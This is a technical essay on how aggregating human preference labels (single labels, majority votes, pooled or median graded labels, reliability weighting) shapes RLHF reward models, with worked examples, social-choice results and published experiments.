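Every extra label on one comparison uses money that could have paid for a label on another. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of one human-annotated preference pair at $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, 12,000 labels cost $1,200 to $8,400. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) gives the example of a 12,000-label budget, which can cover 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times with a majority vote.

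A rough calculation suggests that single labels work better when mistakes are independent. Each wrong label cancels a right one, so n labels that are right with probability p give a signal of n(2p − 1). The noise in their sum grows roughly with √n, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about (2p − 1)√n. The table applies this formula to 12,000 labels from people who are right 70% of the time, and to the workforce described earlier, in which a fifth always picks the worse answer.

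| Design | Label accuracy, no hostile labelers | Signal to noise | Label accuracy, one fifth hostile | Signal to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 comparisons, one label each | 70.0% | 43.8 | 56.0% | 13.1 |
| 4,000 comparisons, majority of three | 78.4% | 35.9 | 59.0% | 11.3 |
| 2,400 comparisons, majority of five | 83.7% | 33.0 | 61.1% | 10.9 |

When errors cancel across comparisons, as careless mistakes do, the accuracy gained by voting does not make up for labeling fewer comparisons. Panels help more against a group with a common aim, because its labels do not cancel. If a fifth of labelers are hostile and the honest ones agree with each other, the share of comparisons the hostile group can decide falls from 20% with one labeler per comparison to 5.8% with panels of five.

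*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, 2017) similarly proves that labeling many examples once is better than labeling fewer examples several times, provided worker quality exceeds a threshold. Its algorithm estimates each worker's quality from how often their labels differ from the predictions of the model being trained, so it can detect poor workers even when every example has only one label. Repeated labels make such estimates easier, but weighting people by reliability doesn't always help much. In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), simple weights barely improved on majority vote, while a fuller model of each person's errors recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels.

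Whether more data helps depends on its quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* added 12 million uncurated preference pairs to its starting set and found that the reward model hardly improved, whereas adding curated pairs improved it steadily. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) varied the quality of simulated labels and found that Bradley-Terry reward models did better than an alternative based on ordinary classifiers only when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. If independent labelers are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote needs nine of them to bring the error rate below 10%.

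A developer can save money on repeated labels by varying the number collected for each comparison. If the first two of three labelers agree, the third cannot change the majority. With labelers who are right 70% of the time, reaching the same majority as a panel of three takes an average of 2.42 labels per comparison, and matching a panel of five takes 3.89. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) stops collecting labels for an example once a statistical model's confidence in the label is high enough. With less accurate labelers, it needed 4.07 labels per example where other methods needed five, so the same number of labels could cover about 23% more examples. Early stopping suits binary labels better than graded ones, because three labels on the same side settle which answer a panel of five prefers, but the median strength can still depend on the last two.

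## How does the way labels are combined change the learned reward?

When labelers disagree, the rule for combining their labels changes how far apart a reward model scores two answers. With three or more answers, it can also change which one scores highest.

### The gap on one contested comparison

Suppose three of five labelers prefer A to B, and write g for the score gap r(A) − r(B). If the developer pools the labels, treating each as a separate training example, the average loss is:

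loss(g) = −0.6 log σ(g) − 0.4 log σ(−g)

Training once on the average label, 0.6, gives the same formula, so pooling and averaging binary labels come to the same thing. The slope of the loss, σ(g) − 0.6, is zero when the predicted probability matches A's share of the votes, as in the necklace example, so the best gap is:

g = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives the general condition for a reward model to fit a pair of responses exactly. The first response's score minus the second's must equal the log-odds of the pooled share of labels that prefer the first.

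A majority vote replaces the five labels with a single label of 1. The loss becomes −log σ(g), whose slope, σ(g) − 1, is negative at every g, so a wider gap always lowers the loss and no finite gap is best. Something other than the labels has to limit the gap, such as ending training early or penalizing large scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, which guarantees a single best solution. The table shows the best gap for different votes, with and without that penalty.

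| Vote for A | Pooled labels, no penalty | Pooled labels, λ = 0.1 | Majority label, no penalty | Majority label, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 0.41 | 0.34 | no finite gap | 2.13 |
| 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 1.08 | no finite gap | 2.13 |
| 5 to 0 | no finite gap | 2.13 | no finite gap | 2.13 |

With a majority label, a 3–2 vote and a unanimous vote produce the same reward gap, and λ determines its size. Lowering λ to 0.01 widens this gap from 2.13 to 3.91, which raises the predicted probability that A wins from 89% to 98%. With pooled labels, the same change widens the gap for a 3–2 vote only from 0.34 to 0.40.

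A reward model rarely fits one comparison in isolation. Suppose the data contain many similar comparisons that the model cannot tell apart, and 60% of all labelers would choose the first answer on each. A model trained on the pooled labels still predicts 60%. With majority votes from random panels of five, the first answer wins 68% of the panels, so the best-fitting reward gap is 0.77. Panels of 25 raise these figures to 85% and 1.70. The gap is now finite, but it grows with panel size even though the labelers' opinions stay the same.

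Whether this extra confidence is a mistake depends on why people disagreed. If their tastes differ, 60% is the share who prefer A, and a higher prediction overstates it. Suppose instead that one answer is better, each labeler independently picks it 70% of the time, and neither answer was favoured beforehand. Then A has a 70% chance of being better after a 3–2 vote in its favour, and a 93% chance after a 4–1 vote. Training on pooled labels gives predictions of 60% and 80%, which are too low, while training on the majority label without a penalty pushes both towards 100%. On a close vote, the majority-label prediction is much further off than the pooled one.

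The gap also affects how often the trained language model writes each answer. Under Rafailov and colleagues' objective, the best model multiplies the starting model's odds between two answers by exp(g/β), where g is the gap and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often. With β = 1, A's share of the two answers rises to 60% with the pooled gap of 0.41 and to 89% with the majority gap of 2.13. With β = 0.1, even the pooled gap raises it to 98%. The choice between pooled and majority labels therefore matters less for a comparison of two answers when the penalty is weak, because the model almost always writes A over B with either.

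### Pooled labels and the Borda count

With more answers, the scores have to fit several votes at once. Suppose five labelers compare every pair among answers A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Total of the shares | Majorities won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 |
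| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 | 0 |

A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other by majority. An answer's Borda count is the total of its shares, and B has the highest. Some authors divide the total by the number of answers, which doesn't change the order. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same votes, with colours in place of answers, to show that the option with the highest Borda count may not be the majority's favourite.

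Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled labels ranks answers by their Borda count. The derivation below follows the proof by Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. Write r_i for the score of answer i and p_ij for the share of labelers who prefer i to j. If each pair has the same number of labels, the loss is proportional to:

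loss = −Σ [p_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) + p_ji log σ(r_j − r_i)], summed over all pairs

At the best scores, the slope with respect to each r_i is zero:

Σ [σ(r_i − r_j) − p_ij] = 0, summed over the other answers j

Moving p_ij to the other side gives:

Σ σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ p_ij = Borda count of i

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for answer i against all the others, counting a 60% chance as 0.6 of a win. Training makes this total match the labelers' total for every answer, although the individual predictions may all be wrong.

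An answer with a higher Borda count also has a higher score. If r_i is greater than r_k, answer i has a better predicted chance than answer k against every third answer, and a better than even chance against k. Its predicted total is therefore higher than k's, and so is its Borda count. Equal scores mean equal totals, so ranking answers by score always gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

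In the example, the best scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The reward model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although only 40% of the labelers preferred B. It also predicts that B beats C 82% of the time, though all five labelers preferred B, and that A beats C 78% of the time, though only 60% preferred A. No scores could match all three votes, because matching the two votes involving A would require A to score 0.41 above both B and C, which would make B and C equal.

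Whether A or B ranks higher depends on whether the developer samples C. Without C, A wins by three votes to two. Adding C gives B a full point and A only 0.6, which puts B ahead by 0.2. A second answer much like C would increase the lead to 0.6. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to similar options among the known weaknesses of the Borda count. This matters in RLHF because the developer usually samples the answers from a language model. A model that often produces variants of one poor answer could change the order of the good ones.

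There is also a case for B. None of the five labelers ranks it last, while two rank A last, and the Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable. But rankings don't show how strongly those two labelers object to A.

For the Borda result, Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. If the developer compares some pairs more often than others, those pairs count for more. In the example, A and B receive equal scores if the data contain exactly twice as many labels on A against B as on each of the other pairs. With more than twice as many, A gets the highest score. Two developers could therefore pool labels from the same five people and get different winners because they compared the pairs with different frequencies.

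### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Now suppose the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training. Every share p_ij becomes 1 or 0, and the rest of the derivation stays the same. The predicted wins of answer i must now add up to the number of answers it beats by majority. A reward model trained on majority labels therefore ranks answers by this number, a method called the Copeland rule. In the example, A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so A scores highest.

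Xiao and colleagues call this method Copeland RLHF. They prove that it has four properties when every labeler ranks all the answers consistently:

- If everyone prefers one answer to another, it scores higher. This is called Pareto optimality.
- If more than half of the labelers rank the same answer first, it scores highest.
- If an answer beats every other by majority, it scores highest.
- If the majorities form a ranking without cycles, the scores follow that ranking. This is called pairwise majority consistency.

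Pooling the labels guarantees only one of the four properties, Pareto optimality. The example violates the other three because B scores higher than A, even though A is the first choice of three of the five labelers and beats both rivals.

The Copeland rule is Pareto optimal. If everyone prefers B to C, then anyone who prefers C to some third answer also prefers B to that answer. B therefore beats C and every answer that C beats, so it has at least one more win than C.

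The published argument has a gap, because setting the slope to zero assumes that finite best scores exist. In the example, A's predicted wins would have to add up to 2, so each prediction would have to equal 1, which no finite scores can produce. The same problem arises whenever there is a Condorcet winner, since raising its score always lowers the loss. More generally, no finite best scores exist if the answers can be split into two groups such that every answer in the first beats every answer in the second. The optimum is finite only when majority cycles connect all the answers.

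This problem does not change the ranking. Adding the penalty from Siththaranjan and colleagues makes the best scores finite, and it adds a term to each answer's equation that rises with the answer's score, so the argument about order still holds. But the majority labels do not contain information about the size of the gaps between scores. With λ = 0.1, the best scores in the example are 1.13 for A, 0 for B and −1.13 for C. The gap between A and B is the same as the gap between B and C, although three of five labelers preferred A to B and all five preferred B to C.

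The Copeland result also assumes that the reward model fits the vote on each pair separately. Suppose that the same kinds of answers appear under many similar prompts, a new random panel votes on each comparison, and the reward model learns the average outcome. In a large population, 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. With panels of three, A wins 64.8% of the panel votes against B and the same share against C. Adding each answer's average wins against the other two gives 1.30 for A and 1.35 for B, so B still scores higher. With panels of five, A's share rises to 68.3% and the totals become 1.37 for A and 1.32 for B. In this example, a majority vote needs at least five labelers per comparison to change the winner.

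### When each comparison has one label

When exactly one labeler judges each pair of answers, pooled and majority labels are identical. Xiao and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF then satisfies pairwise majority consistency and finds the Condorcet winner if one exists. They suggest that this explains why RLHF works well in practice despite the failures described above.

This explanation is weaker than it looks, because the majority in the theorem is a single label for each pair. The reward model recovers the winner according to the labels collected, which need not be the answer that most people prefer. In the example, if the developer picks one of the five labelers at random for each pair, A beats both rivals with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. B beats both with probability 40%, since it only needs a favourable label against A. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all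 three scores are equal. B therefore ranks first more often than A, even though the theorem holds in every case.

The odds change if one labeler ranks all the answers to a prompt, as Ouyang and colleagues' contractors did, because the reward model then reproduces that person's ranking, which puts A first 60% of the time. But if the network averages over many similar prompts, the shares return to 0.6, 0.6 and 1 under either design, and B again has the higher Borda count.

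Xiao and colleagues say the agreement with majority preferences is largely an incidental result of the cost of labels. They recommend taking a majority vote when developers do collect several labels per comparison.

### Reward models that cannot give every score

So far, the reward model could give each answer any score. A real reward model computes the score from features, numbers that describe the prompt and the answer, which limits the rankings it can produce. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a minimal example in which three answers have a single feature with the values 0, 1 and 2. A score that multiplies the feature by a weight can rank the answers in ascending or descending order of the feature, but not in any of the other four orders.

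Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear rewards, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. A reward model is linear in this sense if its developer freezes the rest of the network and trains only the output layer. They prove that a linear reward learned from pooled labels can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The result covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses.

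A numerical version of their construction shows how this can happen. Answers F, G and H have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Three of five labelers rank them F, G, H and the other two rank them in reverse, so every pair splits 60 to 40. The best-fitting scores for F, G and H are evenly spaced, at about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. The first feature is also evenly spaced, so the fit gives it a weight of about 0.27 and the second feature a weight of zero.

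Next, the developer adds a near-copy of each answer. F′ and G′ are 0.01 lower than the originals on the first feature, and H′ has the features (−0.01, 0.005). Suppose the three labelers weight the features 1 and 3, and the other two labelers weight them −1 and 0. All five then prefer H′ to H, since H′ is worth 0.005 to the first group and 0.01 to the second, while H is worth 0 to both. But the near-copies hardly change the fitted weights, so the reward model scores H′ about 0.003 points below H.

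The original proof gives the larger group weights of 1 and 1, but with those weights the group would prefer H to H′. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof contains an incorrect value and that a corrected value still establishes the theorem, as the weights of 1 and 3 used here do.

A gap of 0.003 points would have almost no effect on a language model, so the example is more worrying in principle than in practice. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the mechanism behind it. Disagreement between labelers keeps the weights small, so the fit in effect trades one weight off against another. Comparisons between very different answers, or along directions that are common in the data, influence this tradeoff most, while a unanimous preference between two similar answers has little influence.

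Majority labels solve the problem in this example. The majorities follow the larger group's ranking, which a linear reward can produce. Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority labels recovers the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it, so H′ scores above H. If no linear reward can produce the majority ranking, the learned reward must reverse at least one majority. It may reverse a unanimous one, because the labels do not distinguish a 3–2 majority from a 5–0 majority. Ge and colleagues prove that every rule for linear rewards that uses only the direction of each majority has this weakness.

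The median ranking can also contradict a unanimous preference when the developer restricts the choice to rankings that a linear reward can produce, even though it uses the size of each majority. Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule that first discards every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. It then fills the places from the top down, each time choosing, from the answers a linear reward can put there, the one with the most majority wins. To apply the rule, the developer must record which votes were unanimous as well as which answer won each one.

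More flexible reward models do not remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that pooling labels can still violate Pareto optimality when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, even with only three labelers. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Better data can help. Under certain assumptions, linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the distance between the two answers is the same in every pair. Even then, the rewards can contradict a majority ranking.

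These worst-case results do not show how often a trained reward model contradicts its labelers. Hollender and Kraiczy also note that unanimity becomes rare as the number of labelers grows. Nasipuri and colleagues fitted linear rewards to real preferences from Machine Deliberation, a dataset that records which person gave each label. Their method, which penalizes each violation of a unanimous or majority preference, produced 16% fewer violations than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, so at least some of the violations in the ordinary fit were avoidable.

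### Median graded labels

Xiao and colleagues prove their guarantees for majority labels, which are the same as median labels when the data is binary. They do not cover medians of graded labels, but their proof uses a lemma that is general enough to support some conclusions about them.

To train a Bradley-Terry model on a median graded label, the developer first has to turn it into a target between 0 and 1. On a scale from −3 to 3, a simple choice is:

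target = (median + 3) / 6

For the labels −3, −3, 1, 1 and 1, the median is 1, which gives a target of 0.67 and a best score gap of 0.69 in A's favour. The average is −0.6, which gives a target of 0.4 and a gap of 0.41 in B's favour. Unless the median is at an end of the scale, it avoids the infinite gap that a majority label produces. But the size of the gap depends on the numbers the developer assigns to the grades, even though those numbers don't affect which grade is the median. A median of reported probabilities avoids this problem because probabilities need no conversion.

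The lemma in Xiao and colleagues allows any target for each pair, as long as the targets for "i beats j" and "j beats i" have the same sum on every pair. Median targets meet this condition when the number of labelers is odd, because swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the median. If the reward model can give any score, it therefore ranks answers by the sum of their median targets. This rule differs from both the Borda count and the Copeland rule, and it does not always put the Condorcet winner first. The following labels fit the earlier example, in which three labelers rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Positive labels favour the first answer in each pair.

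| Labelers | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One who ranks A, B, C | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Two who rank A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two who rank B, C, A | −3 | −1 | 3 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The median slightly favours A over both rivals and strongly favours B over C. A's targets are both 0.67 and B's are 0.33 and 1, so each answer totals 1.33 and they receive equal scores. If the developer adds a second answer that gets the same labels as C, B's total rises to 2.33 and A's to 2.00. Extra answers can therefore change the ranking under median graded labels, as they can under pooled labels. Majority labels would put A first with or without the extra answer.

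Combining labels by median preserves Pareto optimality under a reasonable condition. Suppose every labeler prefers A to B and grades A at least as favourably as B against every other answer. Then A's median against each of the other answers is at least as high as B's, and A wins their direct comparison, so A's total is higher. Labelers who apply a coarse scale inconsistently could violate this condition.

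With linear rewards, median graded labels can violate Pareto optimality even when all labelers agree on every pair. In the example with F, G, H and their near-copies, suppose all five labelers agree with the larger group and call the better answer in every pair "slightly better". Every median is then 1, and every target is 0.67. As before, the best scores for F, G and H are evenly spaced, so the fit puts almost no weight on the second feature and scores H′ below H, even though every labeler prefers H′. Averaging the grades would give the same targets and the same error. A majority vote would avoid the error because every target would be 1, and the fit would recover the labelers' shared ranking.

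A developer can also use the median strength as a weight, so that a comparison with a median of 3 counts three times as much as one with a median of 1. The pairs then no longer have the same total weight, so the lemma does not apply, and neither the Borda nor the Copeland result predicts the order of the scores.

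## What do published pipelines do, and what have experiments found?

Among public preference datasets, NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use the rule closest to taking a median label. Other datasets use majority vote or, for rankings, a similar method. Researchers have compared majority vote with several alternatives, but rarely with a median of graded labels.

### HelpSteer's rule for three to five labels

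Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had at least three people score each answer for helpfulness on a five-point scale. If the scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored the answer. Samples averaged 3.41 labelers, so roughly a fifth must have needed the extra pair. The team kept the three scores that agreed most, then removed about 10% of the samples because even those three differed by more than two points. Together, these steps and the vendor's own quality checks removed about half of all the annotations.

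The labelers also compared the two answers directly, on a scale from −3 to 3 without a 0. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, turn these graded labels into one label per comparison as follows:

1. Keep the three labels that are closest together.
2. Drop the comparison if those three span more than two points.
3. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number.
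4. Leave the comparison out of reward model training if the result is 0.

The second step removed 10% of the comparisons, and the last step removed 22% of the rest, leaving 7,118. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same steps on a larger scale, with more than 6,400 labelers from 77 countries and regions. Its dataset has 40,476 comparisons, including those with a label of 0.

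### How close the rule comes to a median

Suppose five labelers give −3, 1, 1, 2 and 3, where positive labels favour A. (NVIDIA uses positive numbers for the second answer, but the arithmetic is the same.) The average is 0.8 and the median is 1. The three closest labels are 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.33. This rounds to 1, so HelpSteer's label is the same as the median.

HelpSteer's rule averages the three of five labels that lie closest together. These three are consecutive in sorted order, so they always include the third label, which is the median. Like the median, the rule can discard two extreme labels on the same side, which a trimmed average of five cannot.

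The table compares the rules on other panels.

| Labels | Average | Median | HelpSteer's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| −3, −3, 1, 3, 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 or 3, depending on how ties are broken |
| −1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0, so left out of training |
| −3, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | dropped |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | 0.25 | −1, 2 or 0.5, depending on the convention | dropped |

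With three or five labelers, HelpSteer's label never favours the answer that the median rejects, because the kept labels include the median and lie within two points of each other. If the median of all the labels is 1, the lowest possible average of the kept labels is −0.33 (from −1, −1 and 1), which rounds to 0. A reward model trained only on the direction of HelpSteer's labels therefore learns from the majority vote on every comparison that the rule doesn't remove.

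The two methods differ more on strength. In the second row of the table, the median is 1 because two people strongly prefer B. HelpSteer's rule drops those two labels and averages the three that favor A, which gives 2.33 and rounds to 2. Opposing labels therefore weaken the median but usually don't change the strength of the majority's preference under HelpSteer's rule.

### Which disagreements the rule removes

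On a scale without a 0, labels that favor different answers are at least two points apart, and only −1 and 1 are that close. Three kept labels that span at most two points therefore either all favor the same answer or are a mix of −1s and 1s. A mix averages 0.33 or −0.33, which rounds to 0, so the comparison does not reach the reward model. The three kept labels therefore agree on the better answer in every comparison that reaches it.

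The effect of a dissenting label then depends on the size of the panel. With three labelers, a single dissenter always removes the comparison from training. With five, at least three labelers must favour the same answer, and their labels span at most two points because each side of the scale has only three grades. A comparison with five labelers therefore always passes the second step. If they split three to two, it usually stays in training with a label as strong as a unanimous panel might give.

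Discarding comparisons on which labelers disagree makes the remaining labels more accurate when people make independent mistakes. If each labeler is right 70% of the time, a panel of three is unanimous on 37% of comparisons, and those labels are right 92.7% of the time. A majority vote would keep every comparison, at 78.4% accuracy. Requiring unanimity also lets a single hostile labeler remove a comparison by disagreeing with the rest of the panel. If a fifth of labelers always picked the worse answer and everyone else picked the better one, panels of three would produce a wrong label on 0.8% of comparisons, against 10.4% under majority vote, but the hostile labelers would remove another 48% from the training data.

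Wang and colleagues support the filtering with weighted kappa, an agreement score that penalises large differences more than small ones. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the score rises from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the zeros are removed.

Most of that rise follows from the selection. Suppose the kept labelers agreed on the better answer, as the selection requires, but chose its strength at random from 1, 2 and 3, and each answer won half the time. Kappa would still be about 0.86. The final figure of 0.878 is therefore weak evidence that people agree on how much better an answer is, and the raw 0.489 is a better guide to what a new labeler would say.

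Wang and colleagues discard some comparisons because they see no way to estimate the true preference with confidence, but these comparisons are not necessarily bad data. When Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements in HelpSteer2, including samples that the published version leaves out, they found more differences of taste and interpretation than errors.

### OpenAssistant's rankings and MultiPref's votes

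OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked several answers to a prompt, and the project merged their rankings by ranked pairs. In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, this rule starts with the largest majority and accepts b over c (42 votes), then c over a (35 votes). It skips a over b (33 votes) because that would complete a cycle. The resulting ranking is b, c, a, which is also the Kemeny ranking.

If a developer then splits the merged ranking into training comparisons, one of them ranks b above a, although 33 of the 60 voters preferred a. The reward model trains on that comparison with the same weight as b over c. When labelers rank only two answers, ranked pairs gives the same result as a majority vote, which is the median of the binary labels.

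Four labelers judge each comparison in MultiPref. Each chooses an answer or calls a tie, and those who choose an answer also mark their preference as slight or significant. Zhang and colleagues combined these labels by majority vote for their experiments. They count about 39% of comparisons as contested, meaning that labelers chose different winners and at least one of them had a significant preference. On 11% of all comparisons, each answer had at least one labeler who significantly preferred it.

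Comparing reward models trained on different datasets cannot show which rule for combining labels is best. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on several datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The model scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2, 79.1% after training on OpenAssistant, and 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which had one labeler per answer. HelpSteer2 had more labelers per answer, but it also had answers from stronger models, a new prompt source and stricter checks, so the extra labelers may account for only part of its 22.7-point gain over HelpSteer.

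### Majority labels against every label

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same data, once with the majority label for each comparison and once with every individual label. They tested each on 500 held-out comparisons from that dataset.

| Training labels | Average predicted chance for the chosen answer, where labelers agreed | Accuracy against individual labels | Score for spotting contested comparisons |
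|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority | 79% | 66.3% | 0.458 |
| MultiPref, every label | 67% | 64.8% | 0.438 |
| HelpSteer2, majority | 75% | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| HelpSteer2, every label | 72% | 67.8% | 0.489 |

Majority labels made the reward models more confident, as the theory predicts. A probability of 79% corresponds to a score gap of 1.32 points, and 67% to a gap of 0.71. The effect on accuracy was too small to measure with 500 test comparisons, because chance alone can shift accuracy by about two points, which is more than the difference between the two kinds of training on either dataset. Reward models that predicted HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores directly gave a similar result. Training on every score narrowed their average score gap on agreed comparisons from 1.57 points to 0.68, while accuracy went from 66.9% to 67.5%.

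The last column of the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen contested comparison gets a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen agreed one. A reward model that reliably gave contested comparisons smaller gaps would score close to 1, and guessing would score 0.5. All four models scored slightly below 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found similar gaps on contested and agreed comparisons, even in models trained on every label.

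That seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which pooled labels on a 3–2 vote produce a gap of only 0.41, but the calculation assumes that the reward model can fit the vote on that comparison. On a new comparison, the model first has to predict that people would disagree. A plausible reason it fails is that features that divide people, such as length, also strongly affect the score, so the model can give a contested pair as large a gap as a clear win.

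Zhang and colleagues also tested two large published reward models on MultiPref. One of them, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, comes from the HelpSteer2-Preference project, so it was trained on labels made by HelpSteer's rule. It scored lowest at spotting contested comparisons (0.400), giving the contested comparison the larger gap about 60% of the time. Its training set contained no visible splits, which could explain the low score, but the model also differed from the others in size and training method.

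A reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's score, instead of a single score, gave better results. Training adjusts both so that the predicted shares of "significantly better", "slightly better" and "tie" match the labels. The model's score for identifying contested comparisons was 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and its accuracy was about the same as that of the ordinary models. This kind of training needs every label, not just the majority or median.

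### Vote counts in the loss

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, keep the split by turning votes into a training target. If v₁ people vote for the first answer and v₂ for the second, the target is:

target = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

The constant c adds c extra votes to each side, and the experiments set it to 1. A vote of 101 to 9 gives 0.91, and a vote of 15 to 14 gives 0.52. The necklace comparison, at two votes to one, gets 0.60 instead of the plain share of 0.67, because three votes are little evidence. A unanimous panel of five gives 0.86, so the best score gap is 1.79 points. With plain shares, a larger gap would always be better.

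The researchers added these targets to DPO and trained two language models on Reddit comments. They then used GPT-4-Turbo to judge each model's answers against those it gave before preference training. The table gives the win rates on 805 general prompts. It includes conservative DPO, which gives every comparison the same target regardless of the votes, here 70% for the preferred answer.

| Method | Target for the preferred answer | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B |
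|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 100% | 55.9% | 32.7% |
| Conservative DPO | 70% | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| DPO with vote counts | Depends on the votes | 57.1% | 55.4% |

For LLaMA 7B, training with vote counts raised the win rate by almost 23 points over ordinary DPO. A fixed 70% target achieved more than 19 of those points, so most of the gain doesn't come from the votes. Ordinary DPO had made the model worse than it was before preference training, and the 70% target undid that damage. A fixed 90% target barely helped, reaching a win rate of only 35.0%. After an adjustment for answer length, the model trained with vote counts won 49.6% of the time, no better than before preference training. For Pythia, vote counts beat ordinary DPO by 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error, and the fixed target did worse than both.

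Reddit votes also differ from comparison labels because users vote on single comments, can vote for both, and may never see one of them. Cho and colleagues treat each comment's upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one, as if users had chosen between the two comments. In another experiment, they computed the targets from GPT-4's scores, so no human disagreement was involved. A language model acting as judge also cannot show whether an answer suits people on both sides of a dispute. Zhang and colleagues found that such a judge named a winner about as often on contested MultiPref comparisons (73.8%) as on those where labelers agreed on a winner (73.1%).

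### Giving reliable labelers more weight

Majority vote counts everyone equally, even someone who is usually wrong. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) instead gives more weight to people who tend to agree with the rest, without using any known correct answers. Each person labels the same set of comparisons −1 or 1. The method measures how strongly each pair of people's labels vary together and uses the leading eigenvector of the resulting covariance matrix as the weights. The sign of the weighted sum of labels then decides each comparison.

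The researchers simulated 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 people, who compared the movements of a simulated walking robot. Most individuals were wrong 15% to 40% of the time. The weighted vote made fewer errors than majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. Its advantage grew when some people were much more reliable than others. In one crowd of 15, the weighted vote was about four points more accurate, and robots trained on its labels performed better on all three movement tasks than robots trained on majority-vote labels. In another crowd of 15, where the two votes were about equally accurate, there was little difference in the robots' performance.

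These conditions favour weighting because the simulated people make independent mistakes and everyone labels every comparison. In most language model datasets, hundreds or thousands of people divide the comparisons and rarely judge the same pair. Because the labels are binary, the majority vote is a median and the weighted vote is a weighted median. The experiment therefore tests equal against unequal weights, not the median against the average.

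In another simulation, 11 people wanted a hopping robot to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in the robot's training, when few movements achieved both aims, the weights separated the two groups, and most of the minority's weights were negative. A negative weight reverses a person's label, so a minority member's vote for one movement counts as a vote for the other. Chhan and colleagues see the separation as a way to find minority groups and learn a reward for each. A developer who used only the weighted vote would be treating people in the minority as unreliable because they had a different aim.

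Huang, Zong and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their method estimates each annotator's reliability, infers a true label for each comparison, and gives more weight in training to comparisons with strong agreement. They report better results than widely used RLHF methods on language model benchmarks. Like HelpSteer's filter, the method favors agreement, but it adjusts weights instead of excluding data. It also makes the same assumption, that a contested comparison has a true answer which some labelers missed.

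### Is the strength of a preference useful?

When a panel has an odd number of annotators and none gives a label of zero, the median graded label and a majority vote pick the same answer. The median can then improve on majority vote only if the strength of preference it records helps training. Several experiments have tested whether strength helps, all using labels made by HelpSteer's rule.

Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on HelpSteer2-Preference with three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss, where m is the strength of the label, from 1 to 3:

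regular: −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

margin: −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)

scaled: −m · log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

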